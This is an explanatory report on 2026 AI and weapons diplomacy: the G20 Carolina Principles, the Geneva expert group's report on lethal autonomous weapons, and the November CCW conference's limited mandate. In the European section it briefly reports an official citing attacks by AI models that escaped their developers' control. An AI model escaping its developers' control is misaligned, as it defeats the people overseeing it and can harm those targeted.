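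China endorsed the Carolina Principles, but nine days after the ministers' meeting the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* published a commentary criticizing them. In *"卡罗来纳原则"藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), roughly "The 'Carolina Principles' conceal America's self-interested calculations", a Fudan University scholar argues that Washington wants lighter rules abroad so that American companies can sell chips, cloud services and models there. The same government withholds advanced chips from China. The scholar warns that developing countries may find AI cheaper to adopt at first but later become dependent on foreign suppliers. The commentary does not mention China's endorsement.

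American commentators see a similar motive. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the progress of Chinese models had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem". If so, the Principles are partly a way for the United States to compete with China, even though both countries endorsed them.

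### Unity, or a refusal to build institutions

Lutnick called the outcome "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), and said it would give entrepreneurs the confidence to invest. Supporters can fairly point out that rivals rarely agree about AI. The meeting also allowed Kratsios to hold talks with China's science minister, Yin Hejun, only days after an account affiliated with Chinese state television had attacked leading American AI companies.

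The agreement is weak evidence of cooperation because neither the United States nor China gave up anything substantial. Each wanted to promote its own AI industry before the meeting and remained free to do so afterwards. The economic benefits that supporters expect are also uncertain. Musk predicted that AI could enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30 percent, but most of that gain might come from the technology even without the Principles.

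Critics are more concerned about the international bodies that the G20 might have created. Stan argues that the US position was effective because it was procedural. The United States asked other governments not to create bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing weaker rules. Stan adds that governments cite the G20's language when they make domestic policy.

After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which watches for dangers to the world's financial system. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister and a former chair of the board, cited it as a comparison when Altman proposed an international forum on AI standards at the G7 summit in June 2026, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, the board's current chair told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks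 using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

Such a forum could provide much that an agreement to limit military AI would need, including shared definitions, accepted tests and people able to judge whether a government was complying. At Chapel Hill, the ministers offered only to allow for "engagement in international discussions". Critics are right that the hosts wanted no new institutions and that the other members put none in the text, but the G20 has not formally ruled out creating one. Its earlier promises to discuss international governance had not produced an institution either.

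### The European reservation and the calls for standards

The European Union endorsed the Principles but also asked for close coordination between governments, which the Principles lack. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told Bloomberg that this coordination was needed against new threats, citing recent attacks by AI models that had escaped their developers' control. "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries," she added.

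In Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), Virkkunen argued that American safeguards often address the same concerns as European ones but come from court cases and state laws. The Trump administration has developed a voluntary review of some advanced models before release, which can give officials access for up to 30 days. Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model. The White House does not plan to publish the review framework, so other governments cannot easily compare its methods with their own.

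Two of the executives at Chapel Hill, Hassabis and Altman, also wanted more than the ministers agreed to. Hassabis urged G20 officials to set up safety tests for AI systems. Altman backed faster adoption but said work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved. Both raised the need for international standards and oversight, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the meeting.

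Altman had described such a body in more detail in June. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), it would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. These proposals are also commercially motivated. Critics of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic say regulation could favour the leading companies over smaller competitors. The Brookings Institution commentary *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) accepts the idea of common standards but calls for governments and civil society to help write them.

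Membership is another difficulty. OpenAI's Chris Lehane described the forum as a place for democratic countries to work together, which would leave out China. China called instead for a global AI organisation open to every country, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. The G20 includes both China and the leading democracies, so it is one of the few existing groups where they could discuss common tests. The US did not use its presidency for this, and three weeks after Chapel Hill, at the United Nations, Kratsios also rejected global governance of AI.

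### The Florida summit

As of 6 December 2026, the leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that belongs to the president's family. It will be the first G20 summit in the United States since 2009, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The hosts plan to present the Carolina Principles for formal adoption.

Some analysts expect the leaders to leave without a joint declaration, according to *Преди срещата на Г-20* (2026), a preview in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. Relations were already poor at the foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta in October, when the hosts cancelled the group photograph because European officials refused to stand beside Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister. If the leaders cannot agree, the Principles will remain endorsed only by ministers.

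Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation in place of Vladimir Putin. South Africa remains excluded. According to Sega's *САЩ не поканиха Украйна на Г-20*, the White House has also not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and other international organisations, saying the invitations were for leaders of sovereign states. G20 leaders often rely on such organisations to carry out their agreements.

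Trump told Fox News that Xi Jinping would attend the G20 summit in Miami and meet him there, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) also attributes the news to Trump. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Trade is likely to dominate because the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Standart expects Washington to ask China to license rare metal exports faster and make the farm purchases it has promised, and Beijing to seek relief from restrictions on chips and AI.

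The two leaders could also return to the understanding on military AI that US officials reported after their November meeting, though neither the Carolina Principles nor the announced summit themes provide for it. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has said AI will be at the centre of its programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

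## What governments agreed about autonomous weapons in Geneva in September 2026

Two days after G20 ministers finished their meeting in Chapel Hill, governments in Geneva adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), a subject the G20 had not addressed. It is the final report of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2017. The report sets out "elements" for a possible agreement, including a description of LAWS that the United States, Russia, China and India all accepted. The elements are not binding, and the firmest of them repeat existing law.

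### How the Group arrived at the text

In 2023 the CCW's members tasked the Group with formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. From the second session of 2024, delegates worked on a "rolling text", a draft that in den Bosch revised as they commented. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, versions appeared in December 2025 and June 2026, followed by draft reports in July and on 3 September. The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is a useful baseline, although delegates had accepted it only provisionally and no part counted as agreed until the whole text was.

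Some of the most contested cuts came at the end. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript of the session on Thursday 3 September, when in den Bosch presented a revised draft with a day and a half left. Switzerland called the draft the minimum needed to move forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil and Belgium also opposed weakening it further. All three countries went along with a weaker text the following night.

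The delegates had not finished by Friday evening, so in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially ending on time. They adopted the report in the early hours of Saturday, but its official date is 4 September.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames the weaker wording on certain states, including Russia and the United States. Delegations that found the report too weak could also have blocked it. But opponents of new rules probably had more bargaining power, because they were satisfied with existing law and would have lost little if the talks had failed, while governments that wanted a treaty needed an agreed text to build on.

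### Which weapons count as autonomous

Paragraph 25 of the report contains a "working characterization" of LAWS, which is looser than a legal definition. The December draft described a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Roughly, this means the system recognises an object as a possible target, decides to attack it, and attacks.

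In September 2025 the draft had only "select and engage", and the proposal to add "identify" became one of the most debated issues of that month's session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. In den Bosch restored "identify" in December, according to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, and all three verbs appear in the chair's account of the final paragraph.

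With the extra verb, a system must now perform all three tasks by itself to count as a LAWS. If a person has already identified an object as an enemy radar and the machine decides only whether and when to strike, a government could argue that the system is not a LAWS. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) quotes an earlier definition that uses only "select and engage", which would cover such a system more easily.

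Delegates also disagreed about whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by what its makers intend it to do. On 4 September, in den Bosch read out a formal statement on how to interpret the paragraph, which is preserved in a United Nations transcript. Under this interpretation, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so a weapon is classified by what it can do. The Group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. For example, an air-defence gun might normally wait for its crew to approve each shot but also have a fully automatic mode. Its manufacturer could say that its primary function is supervised defence, but under the capability test the automatic mode is enough to make it a LAWS.

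The word "lethal" caused a different problem. It has been in the Group's title from the start, but whether a weapon kills anyone depends on how an armed force uses it and who is nearby. An autonomous drone that destroys an unattended radar kills no one, so a government might have claimed that it fell outside the talks. The December draft closed this gap by providing that a LAWS remains a LAWS even when its user only damages objects or injures people. The final paragraph also has a provision on effects, which in den Bosch told delegates to read together with the capability test.

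### A loitering munition used in two ways

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a crew sends one to patrol a valley for two hours and attack any armoured vehicle it recognises. According to in den Bosch's statement, this munition is a LAWS because it determines which vehicles to attack, even though the crew chose the category of target.

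Now suppose the crew has watched six tanks halt at a crossroads and sends the munition against that column. The munition may still select which tank to hit, but people chose the group. The final paragraph treats a "specific group of targets" differently from a category, and in den Bosch's example of such a group was a formation identified by the attacking personnel. A munition that can attack only a group people have chosen in this way would apparently fall outside the characterization. The December draft had no such exception. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* mentions a rights group's complaint that the definition seemed watered down, and this exception may be part of the reason.

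A munition that can either hunt by category or attack a target its crew assigns is harder to classify. Because classification depends on capability, the munition would seem to remain a LAWS even when its crew sends it against the column. The exception would then cover only weapons that are technically unable to hunt by category. A government could reply that the exception applies to the mission, whatever else the weapon can do. In den Bosch's emphasis on capability favours the stricter reading, but the statement does not address weapons with both modes.

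The distinction also holds only if the munition can differentiate one column from another. If the six tanks drive away and a different unit stops at the same crossroads, the crew's original choice no longer determines what the munition will hit.

No delegation challenged the interpretation when the chair, Robert in den Bosch, read it out. Ireland and Colombia later referred to it as part of the basis for future work. But it is an oral statement, and its weight in a later dispute is uncertain.

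### Humanitarian law and the lost paragraph on production

The Group affirmed, as it had by 2019, that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In the revised draft of 3 September, in den Bosch removed a reference to technology from the paragraph on this point, because some rules cover only particular kinds of weapon.

The question of which other law applies was more contentious. Human Rights Watch objects that delegates narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone. In den Bosch and Brazil both said that control is required to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is arguably a little wider than humanitarian law. Either way, the text contains little about police forces or border guards using such weapons in peacetime, when human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort.

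The most important deletion for an arms race was a paragraph on production. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" any LAWS that could not be used lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy those afterwards. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He suggested that the paragraph might return in future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted its removal.

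Like existing law, the paragraph set no limit on lawful weapons, but unlike most of the other elements, it covered factories, stockpiles and exports. The final text also lacks the earlier references to design and development. Armenia had asked for wording on responsible transfers and on the risk of weapons reaching someone other than the intended buyer, but did not find it in the revised draft.

### Control and human judgement

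The December draft contained a requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States would secure it through several measures, including these:

- operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission;
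- make sure that people can deactivate a system in time, or build in a way for it to disable or destroy itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

A week later, Brazil told the preparatory meeting for the November Review Conference that the adopted report still contains a baseline of such measures, according to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Norway said the report lists only some of the relevant measures. Both Norway and France named limits on changes to mission parameters among the missing measures. For example, a naval drone ordered to search one bay for an hour might find no warships and extend its search to the next bay. Under the missing measure, a person would have to approve that change.

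The key phrase also changed, from "human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment", the wording the United States, Norway and the Red Cross all used in den Bosch to describe the final text. "Human" now describes only the judgement, which could allow control through software limits set in advance. Italy said that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". France, however, read the report as reaffirming that humans exercise control over autonomous systems.

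Some governments wanted looser wording on human control for practical reasons. Turkey insisted that the references to control do not require a person to direct a weapon constantly at every phase of its use. It also read one paragraph then under negotiation as allowing autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has already authorised. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. According to Reuters, the United States also sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

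The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed the affirmation that people must retain control and judgement in the use of force, but regretted that the report mostly recalls general rules and lacks the specific guidance that the weapons' developers and users need. This criticism is fair, because an engineer who reads that control is necessary still does not know whether a drone may search for ten minutes or ten hours before someone has to check on it.

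### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Many delegations wanted a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate all the others. The December draft prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibited attacks on civilians and the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

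The adopted text does not include the prohibition on unforeseeable effects, which had the closest connection to autonomy because it dealt with commanders who cannot predict what a weapon will strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states in August to keep this prohibition, which the ICRC regards as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

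The deletion does not make such attacks lawful. Panama stated for the record that nobody may interpret the elements in a way that conflicts with existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons. The United States had argued on 3 September that the Group must state legal principles accurately because its members belong to different treaties. But if the ICRC is right that the prohibition restates current law, the Group failed to agree to repeat an existing rule in the case where autonomy makes it most relevant.

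Delegations disagree about whether the text kept the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it did, and Human Rights Watch found that the text includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Cuba listed the approach among the things the text fails to reflect. The text seems to keep the two-tier structure but lacks some of the content that would have made its prohibitions do more than restate existing law.

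The ICRC had also wanted rules that go beyond existing law. It proposed a ban on LAWS that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. It struggled to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could reliably spare wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it feared that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons too. The Group did not adopt this ban.

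Another ICRC proposal would have restricted LAWS to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are military targets only while someone uses them for military purposes. A weapon instructed to attack a bus carrying troops could still attack it hours later, when it may be carrying schoolchildren. The December draft included a version of this limit, but it was gone by July.

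### Testing, modification and responsibility

The elements also include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. In den Bosch said these rest on a requirement that people can understand how a LAWS will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. In December the measures included legal reviews, realistic testing, training for operators and steps against bias in data. They also covered automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. Norway confirmed that the need to reduce bias remains in the adopted report.

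In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript from 2 September, Mexico said testing had to be realistic because a system's limitations and biases may show up only under conditions as unpredictable as combat. Mexico also welcomed wording on predictability, explainability and traceability, which mean that people can foresee what a system will do, understand why it did it, and reconstruct what happened afterwards.

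All three terms disappeared from the final text, as did reliability. Some delegations had said they were not agreed terms in humanitarian law and had no shared interpretation, so In den Bosch tried to save them on 3 September by clarifying what they meant in this context. Brazil complained that references to predictability, reliability and traceability had been in every previous version of the rolling text. However, the December 2025 version contains none of them, only a more general requirement that people understand a system's capabilities and limitations. They were a recent addition, present in the drafts of June and July 2026.

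The December draft included a requirement to review weapons after significant changes. The final report left it out, which Ireland and France regretted. A software update can alter which objects a drone recognises as targets without any visible change to the drone, so a legal review done before the update may no longer be accurate. The United States said the Group had not had time to agree on when and how to review modifications, and proposed further work.

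The Group repeated its 2019 principle that people cannot transfer accountability to a machine. The December draft was more detailed, with duties to investigate possible violations and measures such as understandable controls and clear instructions for personnel. France said that experts still have to work out how to put accountability into practice. The loss of traceability makes this harder, because if a drone strikes an ambulance and there is no usable record of why, investigators may be unable to tell whether the commander, the operator or the manufacturer was at fault.

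### Reservations about the text

Turkey made the most detailed reservation, a few hours before the adoption. It was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements neither create new legal obligations nor expand existing ones. Turkey reads every "must" in the text as a reference to obligations that a state already has. This affects the paragraph on legal reviews, for example, because Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol that requires them. Turkey also denied that its acceptance showed the rules to be customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It added that nothing in the report obliges anyone to share source code or training data. Other governments would need some access of this kind to check what an autonomous weapon can do.

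Austria, by contrast, told the preparatory meeting that the result was well below its expectations, because the Group had deleted important paragraphs and a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". It still considered the common understanding "no minor feat" and a solid basis for negotiating a protocol. According to the same United Nations transcript, most governments that regretted the cuts took a similar position.

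| Government | View of the adopted text | What it wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Praised the characterization and the paragraphs on human judgement | Several more years of expert work, with voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| Russia | Welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions | A group that remains a forum for discussion |
| China | Welcomed the report and supported further development of rules | A next step acceptable to all, agreed by consensus |
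| India | A strong and balanced foundation | More deliberation, without stigmatising the technology |
| Singapore | A solid foundation | Detailed technical and legal work, and no premature treaty |
| Norway | Clear shortcomings, but enough to start negotiating | Binding rules as an aim, combined with practical guidelines |
| Brazil | Diluted prohibitions and important omissions | A legally binding protocol |
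| Mexico | Too weak on traceability, accountability and predictability | Negotiations on clear prohibitions and regulations |

### What "without prejudging its nature" leaves undecided

The phrase let governments discuss the content of an agreement without first deciding what form it would take. The elements could become a binding CCW protocol, a political declaration, a manual of good practice, or some combination of these. They could also go no further than the report. On 3 September, Portugal and France both reminded colleagues that they were not negotiating a treaty.

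The choice between a protocol and a declaration would change the effect of almost every sentence. In the December draft, for instance, states "should" take steps to reduce bias in a weapon's data. In a protocol, negotiators could make this a legal duty by writing "shall". They would also have to decide matters that a declaration can leave out, such as how many states must ratify the protocol before it takes effect and whether anyone checks compliance.

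Delegates who did not know whether they were drafting law resisted language that sounded legally binding. The Group dropped the paragraph on production because neither "shall" nor "should" was acceptable. Turkey held that "must" is acceptable only where an obligation already exists. The Group could therefore restate existing duties or recommend new measures, but it had no agreed wording for a new duty.

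Singapore defended the delay. It called a binding instrument the "gold standard" for many, but doubted it would be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. Supporters of a treaty replied that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining differences. By the end of the session, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states wanted to negotiate binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.

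The Group recommended only that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the work would continue. The conference extended the talks in November, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

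## Why the November 2026 weapons conference did not open treaty negotiations

The September report left the question of a treaty to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. About 100 governments wanted the conference to open negotiations on binding rules. Russia resisted all week, and the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any one of them could block a decision. Members settled for a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

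### The mandates from 2013 to 2025

CCW members took up autonomous weapons in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they asked the chair of their annual meeting to convene informal expert talks "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. The talks took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, members set up the GGE, which could make recommendations by consensus but had no mandate to draft a treaty.

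Supporters of a treaty hoped to change that at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for stopping them. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support. Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing law applies to autonomy, and others replied that the problem was too urgent for stock-taking. Members eventually told the Group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, called this mandate ambiguous in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*. The coalition counted 68 states in favour of a legal instrument and Human Rights Watch listed 40 that had called for new law, but such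 totals depend on which statements the person counting accepts.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked world leaders to open treaty negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", according to NE Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. A month later, CCW members gave the Group three years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Group, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in remarks published by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. The Group's report was due at the 2026 Review Conference, so members had planned to enter 2026 without having started the negotiations that Guterres and Spoljaric wanted concluded by then.

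In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, Stop Killer Robots suspects that the long mandate was meant to keep the subject away from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The coalition offers no direct evidence of this motive, but several governments did want to keep the subject in the CCW. In September 2026, Russia called discussion in other forums "counterproductive" and India warned against parallel mandates, according to the UN transcript of the preparatory meeting.

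The CCW also had trouble holding ordinary meetings. In 2023 Russia blocked confirmation of the rules of procedure for more than a day, which pushed most of the work into informal sessions without observers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4* describes delegates rushing through their statements in 2024 because they had spent most of the previous day trying to confirm the rules. In 2025 members agreed to a shortened format and skipped the general debate. Their annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

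### The proposal to negotiate

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their call in August 2026, saying the November conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference open negotiations. The seven states wanted a treaty within a year, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, which cited the Guardian. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also asked for a one-year mandate.

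Supporters of treaty negotiations argued that delegates had finished the useful discussion. New Zealand wanted negotiators to deal directly with the disputes left unresolved in September. Panama doubted that a group repeating ten years of debate was worth its cost, and suggested limiting the group to five days of meetings if members merely renewed its mandate.

Reuters counted around 100 states in favour of binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that spoke for a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states had voted for negotiations in New York, a larger number partly because the CCW has only 128 members. Voting for a General Assembly resolution also commits a government to less than supporting a treaty at the CCW, where members would have to negotiate it.

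The positions of the governments in between are less clear. RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement, but also says that European countries and NATO members supported a new protocol or were ready to. France, at least, did not reject binding rules outright. In September it said a new mandate could be a mandate to negotiate, and in November it promoted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

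China was also reportedly willing to support a protocol. In 2021, however, Human Rights Watch recorded that China wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons. Such a ban would let rivals keep developing and stockpiling the weapons, so it would do less to prevent an arms race than one that also covered production.

### What the objectors argued

Russia still held that existing humanitarian law is enough, and at the preparatory meeting it rejected "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". Russia does not accept that governments should restrict a weapon in advance because of what it might do, which is the main reason supporters of new rules give for acting before such weapons are common. Israel has also argued in the CCW that existing law is sufficient.

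The United States objected more to the pace than to an instrument. In September it had requested extra years of expert work, and it also wanted more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. By November it was proposing a five-year timetable. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected that timetable and said states can agree on treaties in 15 months.

The United States was right that hard technical questions remain. France, which was open to negotiations, also wanted experts to do more work on them. But negotiators can work on these questions while they draft a treaty, and the US proposal would have let the talks run until about 2031. Meanwhile, armed forces would keep buying and using autonomous weapons, and each government that bought them would have a reason to resist a ban.

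India, which Human Rights Watch had named among the blocking states in 2021, wanted a framework that accounted for countries' different security situations and did not hinder legitimate research. Unlike Russia, India did not reject new restrictions in September. It asked for more time and for a forum in which governments could compare how they apply the principles already agreed.

### A week without rules of procedure

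On the first morning, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. It accused the EU of politicising the talks, according to the Russian outlet The Insider. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that, in his personal view, many delegations see the EU as hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine and says comparatively little about Gaza. Still, when members argued about observers in 2024, many delegations, including the United States, supported their participation.

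The consensus rule also applies to the rules of procedure, so one government can stop a conference from formally starting. The Review Conference never adopted its rules or agenda. Organisers cancelled some formal meetings, and delegates did most of their work informally and in private. Stop Killer Robots complained that its members could not raise humanitarian concerns with delegates who met without them.

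The dispute over observers also kept members from reviewing how governments were applying the CCW's existing protocols, a routine part of a review conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the missed review "very unfortunate" at a time of increasing conflict, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

On Thursday, Russian delegates demanded changes to the draft report, some in passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The talks then ran past Friday's deadline. Shortly before midnight, many delegates crowded around Russia's representative, and later 15 delegates talked quietly on a staircase.

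Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which carries reporting by the news agency AFP, describes a draft from those last hours. Under the draft, members would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol" to codify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and could have developed further rules "where appropriate". The draft was modest, since the part that was not optional would have restated law that Russia says it already accepts.

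One diplomat told AFP that members were very close to agreeing to negotiate something and that only one delegation actively opposed it. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, was less ready to blame a single country. "Nobody's innocent," he said, suggesting that other governments stood behind Russia. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had deliberately stalled and negotiated in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

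Russia was the immediate obstacle to a negotiating mandate, but the mandate might have failed even without Russian objections. When decisions need consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet as long as another government is willing to block it. The United States had asked for five years and did not want binding rules, so it might have objected later.

### What the decision permits

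The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, after hours of argument over a few words. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. By Rauf's account, under the decision states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Negotiators dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence.

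The instrument is to cover how states apply and implement humanitarian law when they use autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The expert group may also work on other measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding CCW protocol.

The Group's task has grown, although its 2021 mandate also contained the verb "elaborate". Members asked for "possible measures" in 2021 and "elements" of an instrument in 2023, and now they want the instrument itself. Delegates may write complete articles, including prohibitions, and the text could become a treaty without anyone having to start again.

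The CCW's November decision was to "elaborate" an "instrument", which need not be a treaty, and any member can block either the text or the 2028 recommendation on its form. A government could therefore take part for two years and then refuse a binding protocol without breaking any promise made in November. The same verb did produce a treaty on cybercrime. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention, which it adopted in 2024. But the Assembly had specified a convention from the start, and the committee could have voted if consensus failed.

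### Two verdicts on the outcome

Thöni and Nakamitsu both called the decision a "significant achievement". Thöni, quoted by Anews, said that after more than ten years of discussion the CCW had agreed to start work on an international instrument. Nakamitsu acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026, but said the way to one was "still open; it's not closed". She urged governments to start preparing the strongest possible text the following Monday, according to WFTV.

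The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and said governments had missed an opportunity. It told them to find a way to deliver what 163 states had asked for in New York. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns on international law, said members were putting the problem off for another two years. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, called the decision "an empty agreement" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

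The mandate asked the Group for a complete instrument for the first time, so calling it "empty" goes too far. Thöni was generous in telling reporters that the talks would establish which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, because the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were no longer in the mandate. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law gave Reuters a more balanced assessment, calling the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

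The campaigners' preferred mandate would not have removed the main obstacle either, because any protocol negotiated in the expert group would still have needed every state's consent, and Russia could have vetoed it at the end. But a negotiating mandate would have established a treaty as the goal, which would have made a later refusal more embarrassing. With a one-year limit, supporters would also have learned sooner whether agreement was possible, and could have moved to another forum in 2027.

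### Using a majority inside the CCW

The CCW has a procedure for starting negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8, a member can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all members for their views. If at least 65 of the 128 members agree, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this option in August, before the conference failed to agree. Panama also raised it at the preparatory meeting, citing a paper on next steps by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore.

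By early September, Human Rights Watch had counted 70 CCW members ready to negotiate, five more than Article 8 requires. Some of them might hesitate to outvote a military power, since being ready to negotiate does not necessarily mean being willing to bypass the consensus rule. But Article 8 might appeal to governments such as South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate in September and warned against moving the subject outside the CCW.

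The CCW's procedure makes it easier to open a conference than to finish a treaty. Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner" as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents who attended could therefore claim a veto over the result. If they stayed away, the protocol would begin without the countries whose participation is the main argument for using the CCW.

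### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

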